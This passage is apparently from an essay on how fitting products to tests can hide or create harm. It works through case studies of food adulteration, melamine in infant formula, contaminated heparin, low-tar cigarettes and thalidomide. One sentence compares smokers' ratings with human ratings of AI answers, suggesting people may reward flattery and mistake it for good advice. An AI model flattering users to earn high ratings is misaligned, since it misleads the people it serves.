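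Governments can also move the burden of proof to companies. REACH, the European Union's 2007 law on chemicals, gave industry more of the responsibility for managing risks and supplying safety information. A company can benefit from leaving its hazards unexamined when regulators have to prove that a product is dangerous, but it benefits less if it has to supply the evidence itself.

### Questions to ask of each case

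The three views can all be partly right about the same product. A company might tune a product in a way that makes it more harmful, receive a warning and then correct the problem too late. Five questions help to separate these possibilities:

- **Did tuning create or increase the harm?** If the hazard was present from the start and had no effect on the product's score, the case is poor evidence that tuning hides harm. It may still show that the test was inadequate.
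- **Could users judge the harm for themselves?** Customers can put pressure on a company only over problems that they notice and can trace to its product.
- **Could the tests of the time have found it?** If a practical test existed and nobody used it, the remedy might have been as simple as running it. If no such test existed, only follow-up after release, or a decision not to sell the product, could have limited the damage.
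- **Did anyone give a warning, and how good was the evidence?** A vague suspicion is different from a well-supported finding that reached somebody with the power to act.
- **Did correction come in time?** Most harmful products leave the market eventually. What matters is how many people they injured after good evidence appeared, and whether the replacement was safer.

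## Whether tuning creates the harm: adulterated food and heparin

Adulterated food and drugs provide some of the clearest evidence that fitting a product to a test can make it dangerous, because in several cases the poison made the product pass. But these cases also involve deliberate cheating, so they can show less about products that nobody meant to falsify.

### Colour, taste and price

In early nineteenth-century Britain, shoppers judged food mainly by its colour, taste and price. They liked bright green pickles, so some makers used copper to keep the vegetables green. Friedrich Accum, a German chemist working in London, described this kind of adulteration in *A Treatise on Adulterations of Food, and Culinary Poisons* (1820). Confectioners coloured sweets with compounds of copper and lead, and dealers sold dried blackthorn leaves as tea. As in the earlier selection example, a harmful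 pigment spread because it made shoppers judge the product more favourably.

In one of Accum's cases, a man fell ill after eating toasted Gloucester cheese at an inn. The cheesemaker had used annatto, a vegetable dye, to colour the cheese orange. The dye supplier had brightened a poor batch with vermilion, a red pigment, and the druggist who sold the vermilion had diluted it with red lead, assuming it was for house paint. Both sellers had cheated, but neither knew that lead was going into cheese.

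Shoppers could not detect most of these substances, and at first chemists could not detect some of them either. Around 1850 the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Charles Wood, told Parliament that leading chemists could not reliably detect chicory, a cheap roasted root, in ground coffee. Arthur Hill Hassall, a London physician, detected the chicory with a microscope, because the cells of the two plants still look different after roasting and grinding.

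From 1851 to 1854 the medical journal *The Lancet* published Hassall's surveys of roughly 2,500 samples of food and drink, with the sellers' names and addresses. Hassall found chicory in 31 of 34 coffee samples. All 49 loaves in one survey contained alum, a salt that bakers used to whiten bread. Of 28 samples of cayenne pepper, only 4 were genuine and 13 contained red lead, which stayed red when the pepper faded. The microscope worked best for detecting foreign plant matter, while Hassall and the chemist Henry Letheby relied on chemical tests for alum and lead.

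Hassall's counts also include many adulterants that did little harm. People who bought coffee mixed with chicory were cheated but not poisoned. Sellers used whatever was cheap and looked right, so the danger depended on which substance happened to meet those criteria.

The arsenic that poisoned sweets in Bradford in 1858 did nothing to help them sell. Joseph Neal, who made peppermint lozenges, routinely replaced some of the sugar with a cheap white powder, usually plaster of Paris. That October, a druggist's assistant gave him 12 pounds of arsenic by mistake. The stallholder William Hardaker noticed that the lozenges looked odd, got a discount and sold them anyway. About 20 people died and some 200 fell ill. Neal's effort to make cheaper sweets gave him no reason to prefer arsenic to plaster, but it had got him used to adding a powder that neither he nor his customers could identify.

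Parliament passed a general law against adulteration in 1860, and in 1868 it restricted the sale of listed poisons to registered pharmacists. The 1860 law allowed local authorities to appoint food analysts, but few did, and prosecutors had to prove that a seller knew about the adulteration. Under the Sale of Food and Drugs Act of 1875, a court could convict a seller whose food was not what the customer had asked for, even if the seller didn't know what was in it.

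### Melamine and the protein test

By the twentieth century, many food companies estimated protein with a method that the Danish chemist Johan Kjeldahl had published in 1883. An analyst heats a sample in concentrated sulphuric acid, which breaks it down and turns its nitrogen into an ammonium salt. Adding an alkali releases the nitrogen as ammonia, which the analyst distils and measures. For milk, the analyst then multiplies the amount of nitrogen by 6.38 to estimate the protein, because nitrogen makes up a little under 16% of milk protein.

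Melamine is two-thirds nitrogen, so a gram of it registers as about 4.25 grams of protein (0.667 × 6.38). Suppose a litre of milk contains 32 grams of protein and a supplier replaces a quarter of the milk with water. The protein falls to 24 grams, but adding a little less than 2 grams of melamine brings the reading back to 32. *FTIR Spectroscopy Coupled with Principal Component Analysis for Rapid Screening of Melamine* (Pintilii, Mihaly Cozmuta and colleagues, 2026) showed the same effect in brown rice flour, where adding 2% melamine raised the apparent protein from 8.33% to 15.94% without changing how the flour looked.

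In the Chinese case, the false protein was a small part of the finished product. Gossner and colleagues cite an analysis of 40 packs of milk powder that researchers collected from children's homes. The powder was made by Sanlu, the company at the centre of the scandal. Almost all the packs contained melamine, with a median of 1,900 milligrams per kilogram. That much melamine would register as only about 8 grams of protein per kilogram. But infants drank formula every day, and at the median level they took in 40 to 120 times the daily amount that experts convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) later judged tolerable.

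A simple poisoning test would not have raised much concern about melamine. It takes a very large single dose to kill a rat or mouse, and the body gets rid of half the chemical in about three hours. Melamine becomes dangerous when enough collects in the urine to form crystals, which can grow into stones and block the kidneys. Cyanuric acid, a related chemical that was also in most of the Sanlu samples, makes the damage much worse when animals eat the two together.

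Melamine had already caused outbreaks of kidney failure in pets in South Korea in 2004 and the United States in 2007, and in the American outbreak someone had deliberately added it to a pet food ingredient. Parents began complaining to Sanlu about sick babies in December 2007. The Chinese authorities told the WHO that the company detected melamine in its products in June 2008 but did not tell the local government until August. The provincial government heard on 9 September, the same day a Shanghai newspaper reported 14 infants with kidney stones.

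Complaints could reveal only part of the damage. Doctors who screened 2,085 children found stones in 348 (17%), but only a quarter of those 348 had symptoms. Another study, which covered 589 children, found that those without stones were as likely to have symptoms as those with them. Parents and doctors who relied on symptoms would therefore have missed many cases and wrongly suspected others. Authorities counted 294,000 cases after screening 22.4 million people, but Gossner and colleagues think many more children probably had undetected stones.

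Investigators found melamine in formula from 22 manufacturers. Collecting stations that watered their milk had more to sell, and melamine let the diluted milk pass protein tests, so honest stations would have struggled to match their prices. The people who added melamine were cheating, but dairies could have helped it spread by buying the cheapest milk that passed. Those dairies would have tended to end up with more melamine even if their managers had never heard of it.

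Food laboratories kept the nitrogen test but added separate tests for melamine, and many countries set limits of 1 milligram per kilogram in infant food and 2.5 in other food. Pintilii and colleagues tried a faster method that shines infrared light on flour and checks for absorption at melamine's wavelengths. It could detect melamine down to about 1,400 milligrams per kilogram. That is hundreds of times the limit, but melamine at that level adds only half a percentage point to the protein reading. The method may therefore be useful for finding fraud on a profitable scale, though it cannot establish that flour is safe. It also tests only for melamine, so it could miss other nitrogen-rich chemicals that cheats might use.

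### How contaminated heparin passed

Heparin prevents blood clots, and hospitals use large amounts of it during heart surgery and dialysis. Manufacturers extract it mainly from pig intestines. It is a mixture of sugar chains that vary in length and in the placement of their sulphate groups. No laboratory can read the full structure of a chain, so regulators judged heparin mostly by a test of how much it delayed clotting in blood plasma.

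This worked as long as any impurity made heparin weaker. Devlin, Mycroft-West and colleagues call that assumption a "fatal flaw" in *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* (2019). Chondroitin sulphate, a common arthritis supplement, has almost no effect on clotting in its natural form, but adding extra sulphate groups makes it delay clotting much as heparin does. In late 2007 and early 2008, heparin containing this altered substance, oversulphated chondroitin sulphate, reached patients in several countries.

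Hogwood, Naggi and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of increasing the sulfation level of chondroitin sulfate*, measured how closely the contaminant matched heparin in potency tests. In a version of the older European test, which used sheep plasma, real heparin scored 226 units per milligram and contaminant extracted from the tainted heparin scored 181. If the two effects add up, a batch containing 25% contaminant would score 95% as high as pure heparin, compared with 75% for a batch containing the same amount of inactive filler. Human plasma would have exposed the contaminant more clearly, because the contaminant scored only 56 in it, compared with 209 for heparin.

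As a safeguard against foreign substances, technicians compare a sample with standard heparin at several dilutions, because a drug that works differently usually gives a different pattern. The contaminant works mainly through a different blood protein than heparin does, but it still gave a valid pattern, which Hogwood and colleagues found unusual.

The contaminant only partly mimicked heparin. Mendes, Meneghetti and colleagues (2019) found in *Crude Heparin Preparations Unveil the Presence of Structurally Diverse Oversulfated Contaminants* that contaminated samples slowed clotting less than pure heparin did. But a batch only had to be strong enough to pass the test, and 8 of the 12 finished batches they examined contained the contaminant, at levels of up to 25%.

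### The same change raised the score and the danger

The contaminant activates an enzyme in the blood called kallikrein, which releases bradykinin, a substance that widens blood vessels. Blood pressure can then fall sharply. In animal experiments, a drug that blocks bradykinin prevented the fall.

Hogwood and colleagues also made versions of chondroitin sulphate with different numbers of sulphate groups on each repeating unit of the chain. They measured each version's effect on clotting and how much of it they needed to produce a fixed amount of kallikrein. The less of a version they needed, the more dangerous it was.

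| Substance | Sulphate groups per unit | Clotting score in sheep plasma (units per mg) | Amount needed to produce the kallikrein (micrograms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural chondroitin sulphate | 1.0 | under 1 | over 100 |
| Altered version | 2.4 | 41 | 34 |
| Altered version | 3.0 | 129 | 50 |
| Altered version | 3.1 | 141 | 36 |
| Altered version | 3.2 | 138 | 23 |
| Altered version, first batch | 4.0 | 137 | 6 |
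| Altered version, second batch | 4.0 | 142 | 5 |
| Contaminant from tainted heparin | about 4 | 181 | 6 |
| Heparin | not measured | 226 | over 100 |

The natural substance is harmless here and would fail the test. Adding sulphate groups makes it pass and also makes it dangerous, so in this case tuning created the harm. The clotting score levels off at about three sulphate groups, but a fourth makes the substance several times better at producing kallikrein. Someone who cared only about the score would have had little reason to prefer either version, although the one with three groups was much less dangerous. Heparin itself has a high score and produced no kallikrein at the amounts tested, so a substance can slow clotting without this danger.

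*Heparins Sourced From Bovine and Porcine Mucosa Gain Exclusive Monographs* gives supporting evidence from Brazil, where a hospital had used contaminated heparin without seeing any allergic reactions or sudden falls in blood pressure. In laboratory tests, the contaminant from that heparin did not activate the enzyme. The researchers suspected that it had lost some sulphate groups during transport or storage.

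### Counting the people it hurt

Doctors noticed the problem because the reactions were sudden and unusual. In early 2008 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention began investigating allergic-type reactions among dialysis patients, and the manufacturer recalled its heparin in January and February. Chemists identified the contaminant with two techniques. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) is used to determine a molecule's structure from the radio signals its atoms absorb in a strong magnetic field, and capillary electrophoresis separates molecules by how fast they move through a thin tube in an electric field. Guerrini, Beccati and colleagues (2008) worked out the contaminant's structure in detail in *Oversulfated chondroitin sulfate is a contaminant in heparin*.

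The number of deaths is still disputed. FDA's *Information on Adverse Event Reports and Heparin* lists 246 reports of deaths after heparin between January 2007 and May 2008, whatever the cause. Of these, 149 mentioned allergic symptoms or low blood pressure. The Brazilian account gives 81 deaths, and Devlin and colleagues give more than 100 in North America alone. But the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported that the FDA could not determine whether contaminated heparin had caused any of the deaths, because the data were limited and many heparin patients are already seriously ill.

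Most people who received the contaminant probably had no obvious reaction. According to *Complement C1 Esterase Inhibitor Levels Linked to Infections*, patients probably received millions of contaminated doses, but doctors reported only hundreds of reactions. Only some patients may have been susceptible, or the heparin may have done damage that was harder to see and that nobody connected with it.

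Kaiser, Ben Abdallah and colleagues (2014), in *Contaminated Heparin and Outcomes after Cardiac Surgery*, looked for such damage at a St Louis hospital where all the multi-dose vials of heparin received from November 2007 to February 2008 were on the recall list. They compared 220 patients who had heart surgery in those months with 918 who had it in the same months of the three previous winters and the two that followed. Using propensity matching, they calculated how likely each patient was to be in the exposed group, based on age, illnesses, type of surgery and other details, then compared patients with similar likelihoods.

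Of the 220 patients who may have received contaminated heparin, 20.9% had a heart attack, stroke, pneumonia, kidney failure requiring dialysis or cardiac arrest, compared with 12.0% of the other patients. If the heparin caused the whole difference, it harmed about 20 of the 220. The death rate was also higher, at 5.9% compared with 3.5%, but chance could explain that difference in a study this small.

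Kaiser and colleagues did not know which patients had received contaminated heparin, and they present the result only as a hypothesis for larger studies. Pneumonia accounts for most of the difference and was the only individual complication that was significantly more common. Comparing the same months of different years allows for the usual effects of winter, but it doesn't rule out one bad winter for chest infections or some other change at the hospital. The study is weak evidence of hidden harm from this contaminant, but it shows why such harm would be hard to notice, since pneumonia after heart surgery gives doctors little reason to suspect the heparin.

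### What replaced the clotting test

The US Pharmacopeia, which sets American quality standards for medicines, added NMR and capillary electrophoresis tests within about three months and later replaced the clotting test. Szajek, Chess and colleagues (2016) explain in *The US regulatory and pharmacopeia response to the global heparin contamination crisis* that the new strength tests measure how well a sample helps antithrombin, the blood protein through which heparin mainly works, block two clotting enzymes. Hogwood and colleagues found that the contaminant scored about 5 on each of these tests, while heparin scored over 200. A batch with 25% contaminant would therefore score almost a quarter lower than pure heparin, as it would if the contaminant were an inactive filler.

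Technicians now also check heparin's chemical structure, electric charge and range of molecular sizes. An adulterant that imitates heparin in one of these respects may fail in another, so the combination is much harder to defeat than a single measure of strength. But Devlin and colleagues warn that the new methods mainly target the 2008 contaminant and may protect poorly against a different one. They suggest comparing each sample with a library of genuine heparins to detect anything unusual, even if no one has seen it before.

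### Intent to cheat and knowledge of the harm

The watered milk would have looked short of protein without melamine, and the chondroitin would have had almost no effect on clotting without the extra sulphate groups. In both cases the harmful substance helped the product pass. These cases support Wentworth's view that pressure to do well on a test can increase a harm the test doesn't detect. They are weaker evidence about how often this happens by accident, because fraudsters deliberately look for a test's weaknesses.

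People can cheat without intending to injure anyone, or even knowing that they might. A milk supplier could have known that melamine raised the protein reading but not that it caused kidney stones, although that ignorance became harder to excuse after the pet deaths of 2007. Sanlu's managers could not plead ignorance once they had both the complaints and the test result.

Less is known about the heparin case. Mendes and colleagues found the contaminant in 17 of 19 batches of crude heparin and concluded that someone had deliberately added it at an early stage, because such substances do not occur naturally in pig intestines. Some batches contained versions with fewer sulphate groups, which suggests the process was uneven. The adulterators may have understood the chemistry of clotting, or tried cheap substances until one passed the tests. Pew's *Why is the Heparin Case Study Important?* (2012)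 noted that nobody had yet identified or punished the adulterators, so there is no testimony about what they knew.

The difference affects which remedies can work. The threat of prison may deter a supplier who knowingly adds melamine, but it does not affect a dairy that unknowingly favours adulterated milk because it is cheap and passes the tests, unless the law also holds the dairy responsible for what it sells, as the British act of 1875 did with shopkeepers.

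## Whether users can judge a product's safety: low-tar cigarettes

From the late 1960s, cigarette makers sold more and more cigarettes that gave off little tar when a machine smoked them. They didn't have to adulterate anything to do well on this test. The low tar readings, and smoke that felt milder to smokers, misleadingly suggested that these cigarettes were safer.

The danger of smoking was public knowledge by then. In the 1950s, researchers had found more lung cancer among smokers and had caused tumours in mice by painting tar on their backs. Tar is the particulate matter in smoke, excluding water and nicotine. US health officials reasoned that cigarettes with less tar would cause less cancer. In 1966 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, told manufacturers that they could advertise tar and nicotine figures if they measured them in a standard way and made no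 health claims. According to the US National Cancer Institute, the FTC had its own testing laboratory ready by mid-1967.

The machine took a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute until the cigarette burned down to a fixed length. *Cigarette Design* (Kozlowski, O'Connor and Sweeney, 2001) traces these settings to industry researchers who chose them arbitrarily in the 1930s, when nearly all cigarettes were unfiltered and similar in size. The FTC later said in the Federal Register (2008) that it wanted comparable figures and never meant the machine to imitate a person.

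### How air lowered the score

The average tar score of cigarettes sold in the United States fell from 21.6 milligrams in 1968 to 12.0 in 1997. Manufacturers achieved this partly by making cigarettes burn faster, so the testing machine took fewer puffs. They also lengthened the paper wrap around the filter, which made the machine stop sooner and leave tobacco that a person could still smoke.

The most important change was ventilation, one or more rings of tiny holes in the filter that let in air and dilute the smoke. When researchers tested 32 American brands, air from the holes made up between 0% and 83% of the puff, depending on the brand. The amount of nicotine in the tobacco varied much less. Brands with an official nicotine score of 0.1 milligrams contained about 9 to 11 milligrams, close to the American average of 10.2.

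Smokers could undo the dilution by taking bigger puffs. If a fraction d of each puff is air, a smoker who wants as much smoke as in an undiluted 35-millilitre puff needs:

puff size = 35/(1 − d) millilitres

Marlboro Lights were 23% ventilated, so a smoker could get as much smoke from a 45-millilitre puff as from a 35-millilitre puff on an unventilated cigarette. A brand with 40% ventilation required 58 millilitres, and Carlton, at 83%, required an impractical 206. These volumes are calculated as if the share of air stays the same, but it falls as people draw harder on a ventilated filter, which makes compensation easier.

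Smokers drew roughly twice as much smoke per minute as the machine, based on averages across 32 studies of 43 millilitres per puff and 34 seconds between puffs. They also changed how they puffed depending on the cigarette. In one experiment, ten people averaged 52 millilitres per puff from low-tar cigarettes and 39 from high-tar ones.

Smokers could also cover the holes with their lips or fingers, often without knowing that the holes were there. When researchers taped over all the holes on one cigarette, its machine-measured tar rose from 4.4 to 12.6 milligrams. But Kozlowski and colleagues conclude that covering the holes mattered mainly for the most heavily ventilated brands. In one study, women smoked four brands with and without their lips over the holes. Covering the holes increased the carbon monoxide they took in by 239% for Carlton and 44% for another very low-tar brand, but made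 no significant difference for the two less ventilated brands. Two experiments with Marlboro Lights also found no effect. People who smoked ordinary "lights" could get the smoke they wanted by taking bigger or more frequent puffs.

### What smokers took in

A machine with more realistic settings still can't show how a particular person smokes, so researchers measured cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, in smokers' blood or saliva. The National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields of Tar* (2001), usually called Monograph 13, reviewed this work and found little or no relationship between a brand's official nicotine score and the smoker's cotinine level across the general population of smokers.

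Experiments in which researchers choose the cigarettes have often found only partial compensation. In one, five people smoked very low-tar cigarettes however they liked. They puffed harder when the holes were open, but still took in about half as much carbon monoxide as when the holes were taped. Monograph 13 gives more weight to people who switched brands by choice, because smokers need time to adjust to a new cigarette. It concludes that these people appeared to compensate completely for the lower nicotine.

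Cotinine is an indirect measure, since it tracks nicotine and the worry was tar. On the standard machine, brands rated at 1 milligram of tar gave 9.3 milligrams of tar for each milligram of nicotine, while regular brands gave 15.8. If those ratios held for real smokers, somebody who switched from a regular brand to a 1-milligram brand and took in the same nicotine would get about 40% less tar. But harder smoking raises the ratio, especially in the lowest-tar brands, and the National Cancer Institute found that the ratios were similar across brands when a machine smoked more as people do. Results for other chemicals give some support to the cotinine findings. *Protecting public health and the environment*, a paper that argues for banning plastic cigarette filters in the European Union, reports that machine scores for carbon monoxide and cyanide were also unrelated to the levels in smokers'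 bodies, once researchers allowed for the number of cigarettes smoked.

### Whether the lower scores meant less disease

In the late 1960s and 1970s, several studies found less lung cancer among people who smoked filtered or lower-tar brands, and later studies found the same in other populations. But national death rates from lung cancer kept rising, and among white men they did not peak until 1990. The American Cancer Society also ran two very large studies more than 20 years apart. Smokers in the second study used cigarettes with much lower tar scores but had a higher risk of lung cancer, even after researchers adjusted for how many cigarettes they smoked and for how long.

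Monograph 13 suggests why the early studies could have been wrong. People who chose low-tar brands were often worried about their health, so they may have been more likely to quit or cut down later. Adjusting for the number of cigarettes can also mislead. Suppose a man who smokes 20 regular cigarettes a day switches to 25 light ones, each of which gives him 80% as much smoke. His total intake hasn't changed. But if a study compares him with people who smoke 25 regular cigarettes, the light brand will appear to have cut his intake by 20%.

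The mix of lung cancers changed as well. According to *Post-puff respiration measures on smokers of different tar yield cigarettes*, the ratio of squamous cell carcinoma to adenocarcinoma fell from about 18 to 1 in 1950 to about 1.3 to 1 in 1995. Adenocarcinoma tends to grow in the outer parts of the lung. The US Surgeon General's 2014 report, *The Health Consequences of Smoking*, concluded that changes in the design and composition of cigarettes since the 1950s had increased smokers' risk of adenocarcinoma. It could not establish which changes were responsible, but it found suggestive evidence that ventilated filters and certain cancer-causing chemicals called nitrosamines played a part.

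Some evidence conflicts with this. *Filter cigarette smoking and lung cancer risk*, a Japanese study, compared 356 male smokers who had lung cancer with 162 who did not. It found that men who had only ever smoked filtered cigarettes had a lower risk of both types of lung cancer, except that those under 54 had a higher risk of adenocarcinoma. The study is small and concerns filters in general, so it can't settle the question for ventilated ones.

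Monograph 13 did not rule out a benefit from low-tar cigarettes, but it put the burden of proof on anyone who claimed one, partly because a reassuring cigarette can stop people from quitting. If one in ten people who switch to "lights" would otherwise have quit, and quitting would have halved their risk, "lights" would have to cut the risk of everyone who switched by 5% to offset the lost quitting. If smokers compensate completely, the reduction is zero and the switch does net harm, even if each cigarette is no worse than before.

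### Why smoother smoke seemed safer

Smokers were right that "light" cigarettes felt different. A 45-millilitre puff from a Marlboro Light contains about 35 millilitres of smoke and 10 of air. It delivers as much smoke as an undiluted 35-millilitre puff but is less harsh, because irritation depends partly on the smoke's concentration. Cancer risk depends on how much smoke a person inhales over many years, and smokers can't feel that total.

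*The importance of the belief that "light" cigarettes are smoother* (Green, Fong and colleagues, 2015) draws on a 2010 telephone survey of 1,560 current smokers in South Korea. Of those who thought "light" cigarettes were smoother on the throat and chest, 36.3% believed both that they were less harmful and that they gave smokers less tar. Of the other smokers, 2.1% believed both. The link remained very strong after adjustment for age, education, health worries and other differences.

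The survey can't show that smoothness caused the belief. Some people may have heard that "lights" were safer and then expected them to feel smoother, and some people tend to agree with any statement an interviewer reads out. Green and colleagues also didn't know which respondents smoked "lights". But surveys in several other countries have found the same association.

Many smokers knew something about compensation but still wrongly believed that "lights" were less harmful. In the national survey reported in *Misperceptions of "light" cigarettes abound*, 58.6% of people who smoked "lights" agreed that how a person puffs can affect how much tar and nicotine they take in. Yet 41.8% thought "lights" were less harmful. Only 24.2% thought that how people hold a cigarette makes a difference.

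### What the manufacturers knew

Companies learned early on that smokers abandoned brands that actually gave them less nicotine. To succeed, a cigarette had to give a low reading on the testing machine but let smokers take in more. Market selection might have produced such cigarettes without anyone intending it, but documents that later became public show that company scientists designed them deliberately. The scientists called these cigarettes "elastic" or "compensatable".

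In 1975 a researcher at Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro, reported that smokers of regular Marlboros in a company study took in no less smoke when they smoked Marlboro Lights. A 1977 document from British American Tobacco discussed whether the company should "cheat" smokers by designing cigarettes to do well in official tar rankings but deliver more to people. In 1984 the company proposed designs that would let smokers get much more, "irrespective of the ethics involved".

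An experiment at another company, R. J. Reynolds, shows that cigarettes with the same official score could deliver different amounts of nicotine. In 1994 its researchers compared filters with holes to filters with slots. Both versions gave 0.11 milligrams of nicotine on the standard test. With 50-millilitre puffs every 30 seconds, the version with holes gave 0.53 milligrams and the one with slots gave 0.67. The difference disappeared with another tobacco blend.

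Competitors did expose one misleading design. Brown & Williamson's Barclay cigarette had air channels that ran to the end of the filter, where a smoker's lips could easily block or crush them. Rival companies complained to the FTC that Barclay's 1-milligram tar score was far too low, and the courts agreed that the test could not properly measure cigarettes with that filter. The rivals had less reason to complain about ordinary ventilation, because they used it themselves.

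People outside the tobacco companies also knew that smokers varied their intake. A 1974 Philip Morris memo argued that the company had no moral duty to tell the FTC, because health officials already advised people to take fewer puffs and scientists had published papers on the subject. In 2006 a US federal judge rejected this kind of defence in the government's racketeering case against the companies. She found that they had not disclosed all they knew about compensation, and had falsely marketed "light" cigarettes as less harmful to keep people smoking.

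### How the test and the word "light" were withdrawn

The FTC asked the National Cancer Institute to review the test in 1994 and proposed changes to it in 1997. Cigarette companies wanted to keep the existing method, while health agencies asked for a wider scientific review first. The FTC withdrew its 1966 guidance in November 2008, 25 years after the *New England Journal of Medicine* published the study "Smokers of low-yield cigarettes do not consume less nicotine".

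The four largest American manufacturers objected that a single standard was better than none, and that without one each company might choose its own method. They had a point about comparability, but the FTC replied in the Federal Register that the figures were "confusing at best". It also rejected adding disclaimers such as "results may vary". The FTC had never defined the word "light", and manufacturers had used it on the basis of the machine scores. In 2009 Congress banned "light", "mild" and "low" from American cigarette packets and advertising, effective the following year.

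Australian companies had stopped using such words in 2006 under a legal settlement, but they kept colours associated with different levels of ventilation. Winnall, Haynes and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Filter Ventilation and Expanded Tobacco*, tested 24 varieties from eight Australian brands bought in 2023. All but one had ventilated filters, and those named "gold" were on average more ventilated than those named "red".

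Winnall and colleagues measured tar with both the standard test and a more intensive one, which took 55-millilitre puffs every 30 seconds with all the ventilation holes covered. Cigarettes with more ventilation produced less tar on the standard test but not on the intensive one. Covering the holes makes that result almost inevitable, but it does show that smokers who got round the dilution could get at least as much tar from these cigarettes as from less ventilated ones. Neither test can predict what a person will inhale, because the puffs are fixed and people change how they smoke to suit the cigarette. A new Australian law bans names that imply less harm, including colours, but the researchers would still expect ventilation to make smoke feel smoother.

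### What smokers' approval could measure

Smokers could accurately report what they enjoyed. In *Australian Smokers' Sensory Experiences and Beliefs Associated with Menthol and Non-Menthol Cigarettes*, 75.9% of menthol smokers said that smooth cigarettes were more enjoyable than harsh ones. A company could have used that answer to make cigarettes that smokers liked, but it would have learned nothing about cancer from it, however many smokers it asked.

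Asking smokers to rate safety directly would not have solved the problem, because some would have judged it by smoothness. In the same survey, 29.8% thought harsh cigarettes did more damage. Smokers also had no practical way to learn from experience, since lung cancer usually takes decades to develop and a smoker can't tell whether another brand would have prevented it. Ratings of AI answers could have a similar weakness if people prefer flattery and also take it as a sign of good advice.

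The comparison has limits. Smokers were addicted to nicotine, which gave them a strong reason to undo the effect of the holes, and people who use an AI assistant may have no such reason. Researchers also already knew that tar was dangerous, so they knew to check whether smokers were getting less of it, and they could measure cotinine, which did not depend on the machine or on anyone's opinion of the smoke. If nobody had suspected tar, a cotinine test would have shown only that people who smoked "lights" were getting the nicotine they wanted.

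## Whether better tests could have caught it: thalidomide

Some companies have sold a product without checking it for any harm. In 1937 customers in the southern United States wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, which doctors had safely used as tablets and powder to treat streptococcal infections. The chief chemist of the S.E. Massengill Company in Tennessee found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company's laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance and found them satisfactory, and the company then sent out 633 shipments of Elixir Sulfanilamide.

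Diethylene glycol is an antifreeze that destroys the kidneys. Inspectors recovered all but about 6 of the 240 gallons, and the rest killed 105 people, according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage* (1995). Many were children with sore throats. A few simple animal tests or a search of the medical journals would have revealed the danger, but American law required neither. The FDA could seize the medicine only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which made the label false. In 1938 Congress passed a law that made companies submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for governments to approve advanced AI models before release, opens with this story.

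Nobody at Massengill ran a safety test. The makers of thalidomide did test their drug on animals, and they advertised the results.

### A sleeping pill that did not kill mice

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal first made thalidomide while looking for an antibiotic. It didn't work as one, but it made people sleepy. The usual sleeping pills of the 1950s were barbiturates, which can kill in an overdose, so a safer pill would have been valuable.

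*The History of Thalidomide* (Botting, 2002) describes the tests that the company's researchers published in 1956. An oral dose of 300 milligrams of phenobarbitone, a barbiturate, per kilogram of body weight killed half the mice in a group. For glutethimide, another sedative, the figure was 600 milligrams. Thalidomide did not kill mice even at more than 5,000 milligrams per kilogram. Mice, rats, guinea pigs and rabbits also seemed to tolerate smaller doses of thalidomide for 30 days.

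But thalidomide barely dissolves in water, and the researchers never measured how much of it reached the animals' blood. George Somers, the chief pharmacologist at Distillers, which sold the drug in Britain, pointed out in 1960 that the mice might have survived because they absorbed so little. He later gave mice a finely ground version in sugar solution and was shocked to find it highly toxic. Grünenthal had just begun selling a similar preparation as a sedative that was supposedly safe for children.

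The lethal dose was therefore a poor stand-in for safety, even apart from the risks in pregnancy. A company that selects chemicals because they don't kill mice may end up favouring ones that mice don't absorb. But there is no sign that Grünenthal repeatedly adjusted thalidomide to improve its score, so the case is weak evidence about whether tuning creates harm. The damage to unborn children was an omitted harm, because none of these tests covered it.

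The first report on patients was no more thorough. A doctor gave the drug to 300 people without a placebo group and did not say how long they took it. Grünenthal began selling thalidomide without a prescription in October 1957, under the name Contergan. According to *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil*, the company's leaflets had recommended it to pregnant women since 1956. Doctors soon found that it relieved morning sickness. The drug reached 46 countries and was advertised as completely safe.

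### Nerve damage and missing limbs

From April 1959, doctors and pharmacists told Grünenthal about patients with cold hands and feet, tingling and giddiness. That October a neurologist, R. Voss, wrote to the company about three patients who had developed nerve damage after a year on the drug. Grünenthal replied that "no such side effects have come to our notice". By the end of May 1961 there were at least 1,300 known cases, and the company took steps to make the drug prescription-only.

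Meanwhile, German doctors were seeing babies with phocomelia, a condition in which the long bones of the limb are short or missing, so the hands or feet grow almost directly from the trunk. One clinic in Krefeld had seen four limb deformities in all of the 1950s, then saw 13 in ten months. Doctors considered infections, radiation and contraceptive chemicals before they considered a sleeping pill.

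By August 1961 the paediatrician H. Weicker had details of 20 affected children, and five of the mothers had mentioned Contergan. He dismissed the drug as the cause because he had been led to believe that Americans used thalidomide widely and had no such births. In fact it was not on sale there. Weicker had also written to American medical centres, and the only one that reported cases was in Cincinnati, where the company seeking US approval for the drug was based.

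Widukind Lenz, a Hamburg paediatrician, learned more by asking a more specific question. Tantibanchachai reports in *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* that about 20% of the mothers in his early survey said they had taken thalidomide. When he asked all the parents about it by name, half said yes. He warned Grünenthal in mid-November 1961.

In Sydney, the obstetrician William McBride delivered three babies with similar malformations between 4 May and 8 June 1961. Thalidomide was the only drug in all three mothers' notes, and within a week he had persuaded his hospital to stop using it. He asked a professor of pharmacology to test it on animals, but the professor thought the evidence too weak to justify the cost. McBride also told Distillers' Australian staff, who assured him they would pass on his concern. The report reached the company in London on 21 November. By early December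 thalidomide was off the market in Germany and Britain.

Some experts were still unconvinced. In April 1962 Josef Warkany, a leading authority on birth defects, noted that some women had taken thalidomide in pregnancy and had healthy babies, while some mothers of affected children said they had never taken it. Both observations had simple explanations. The drug damages an embryo only between about 20 and 36 days after conception, and some combined medicines contained it without naming it. Warkany later said the real proof came when the epidemic ended after the drug's withdrawal.

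*Thalidomide-induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015) puts the number of children born with severe defects at more than 10,000 worldwide. About 5,000 of them were in West Germany, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*. Neither figure includes miscarriages.

### Whether a 1950s laboratory could have found it

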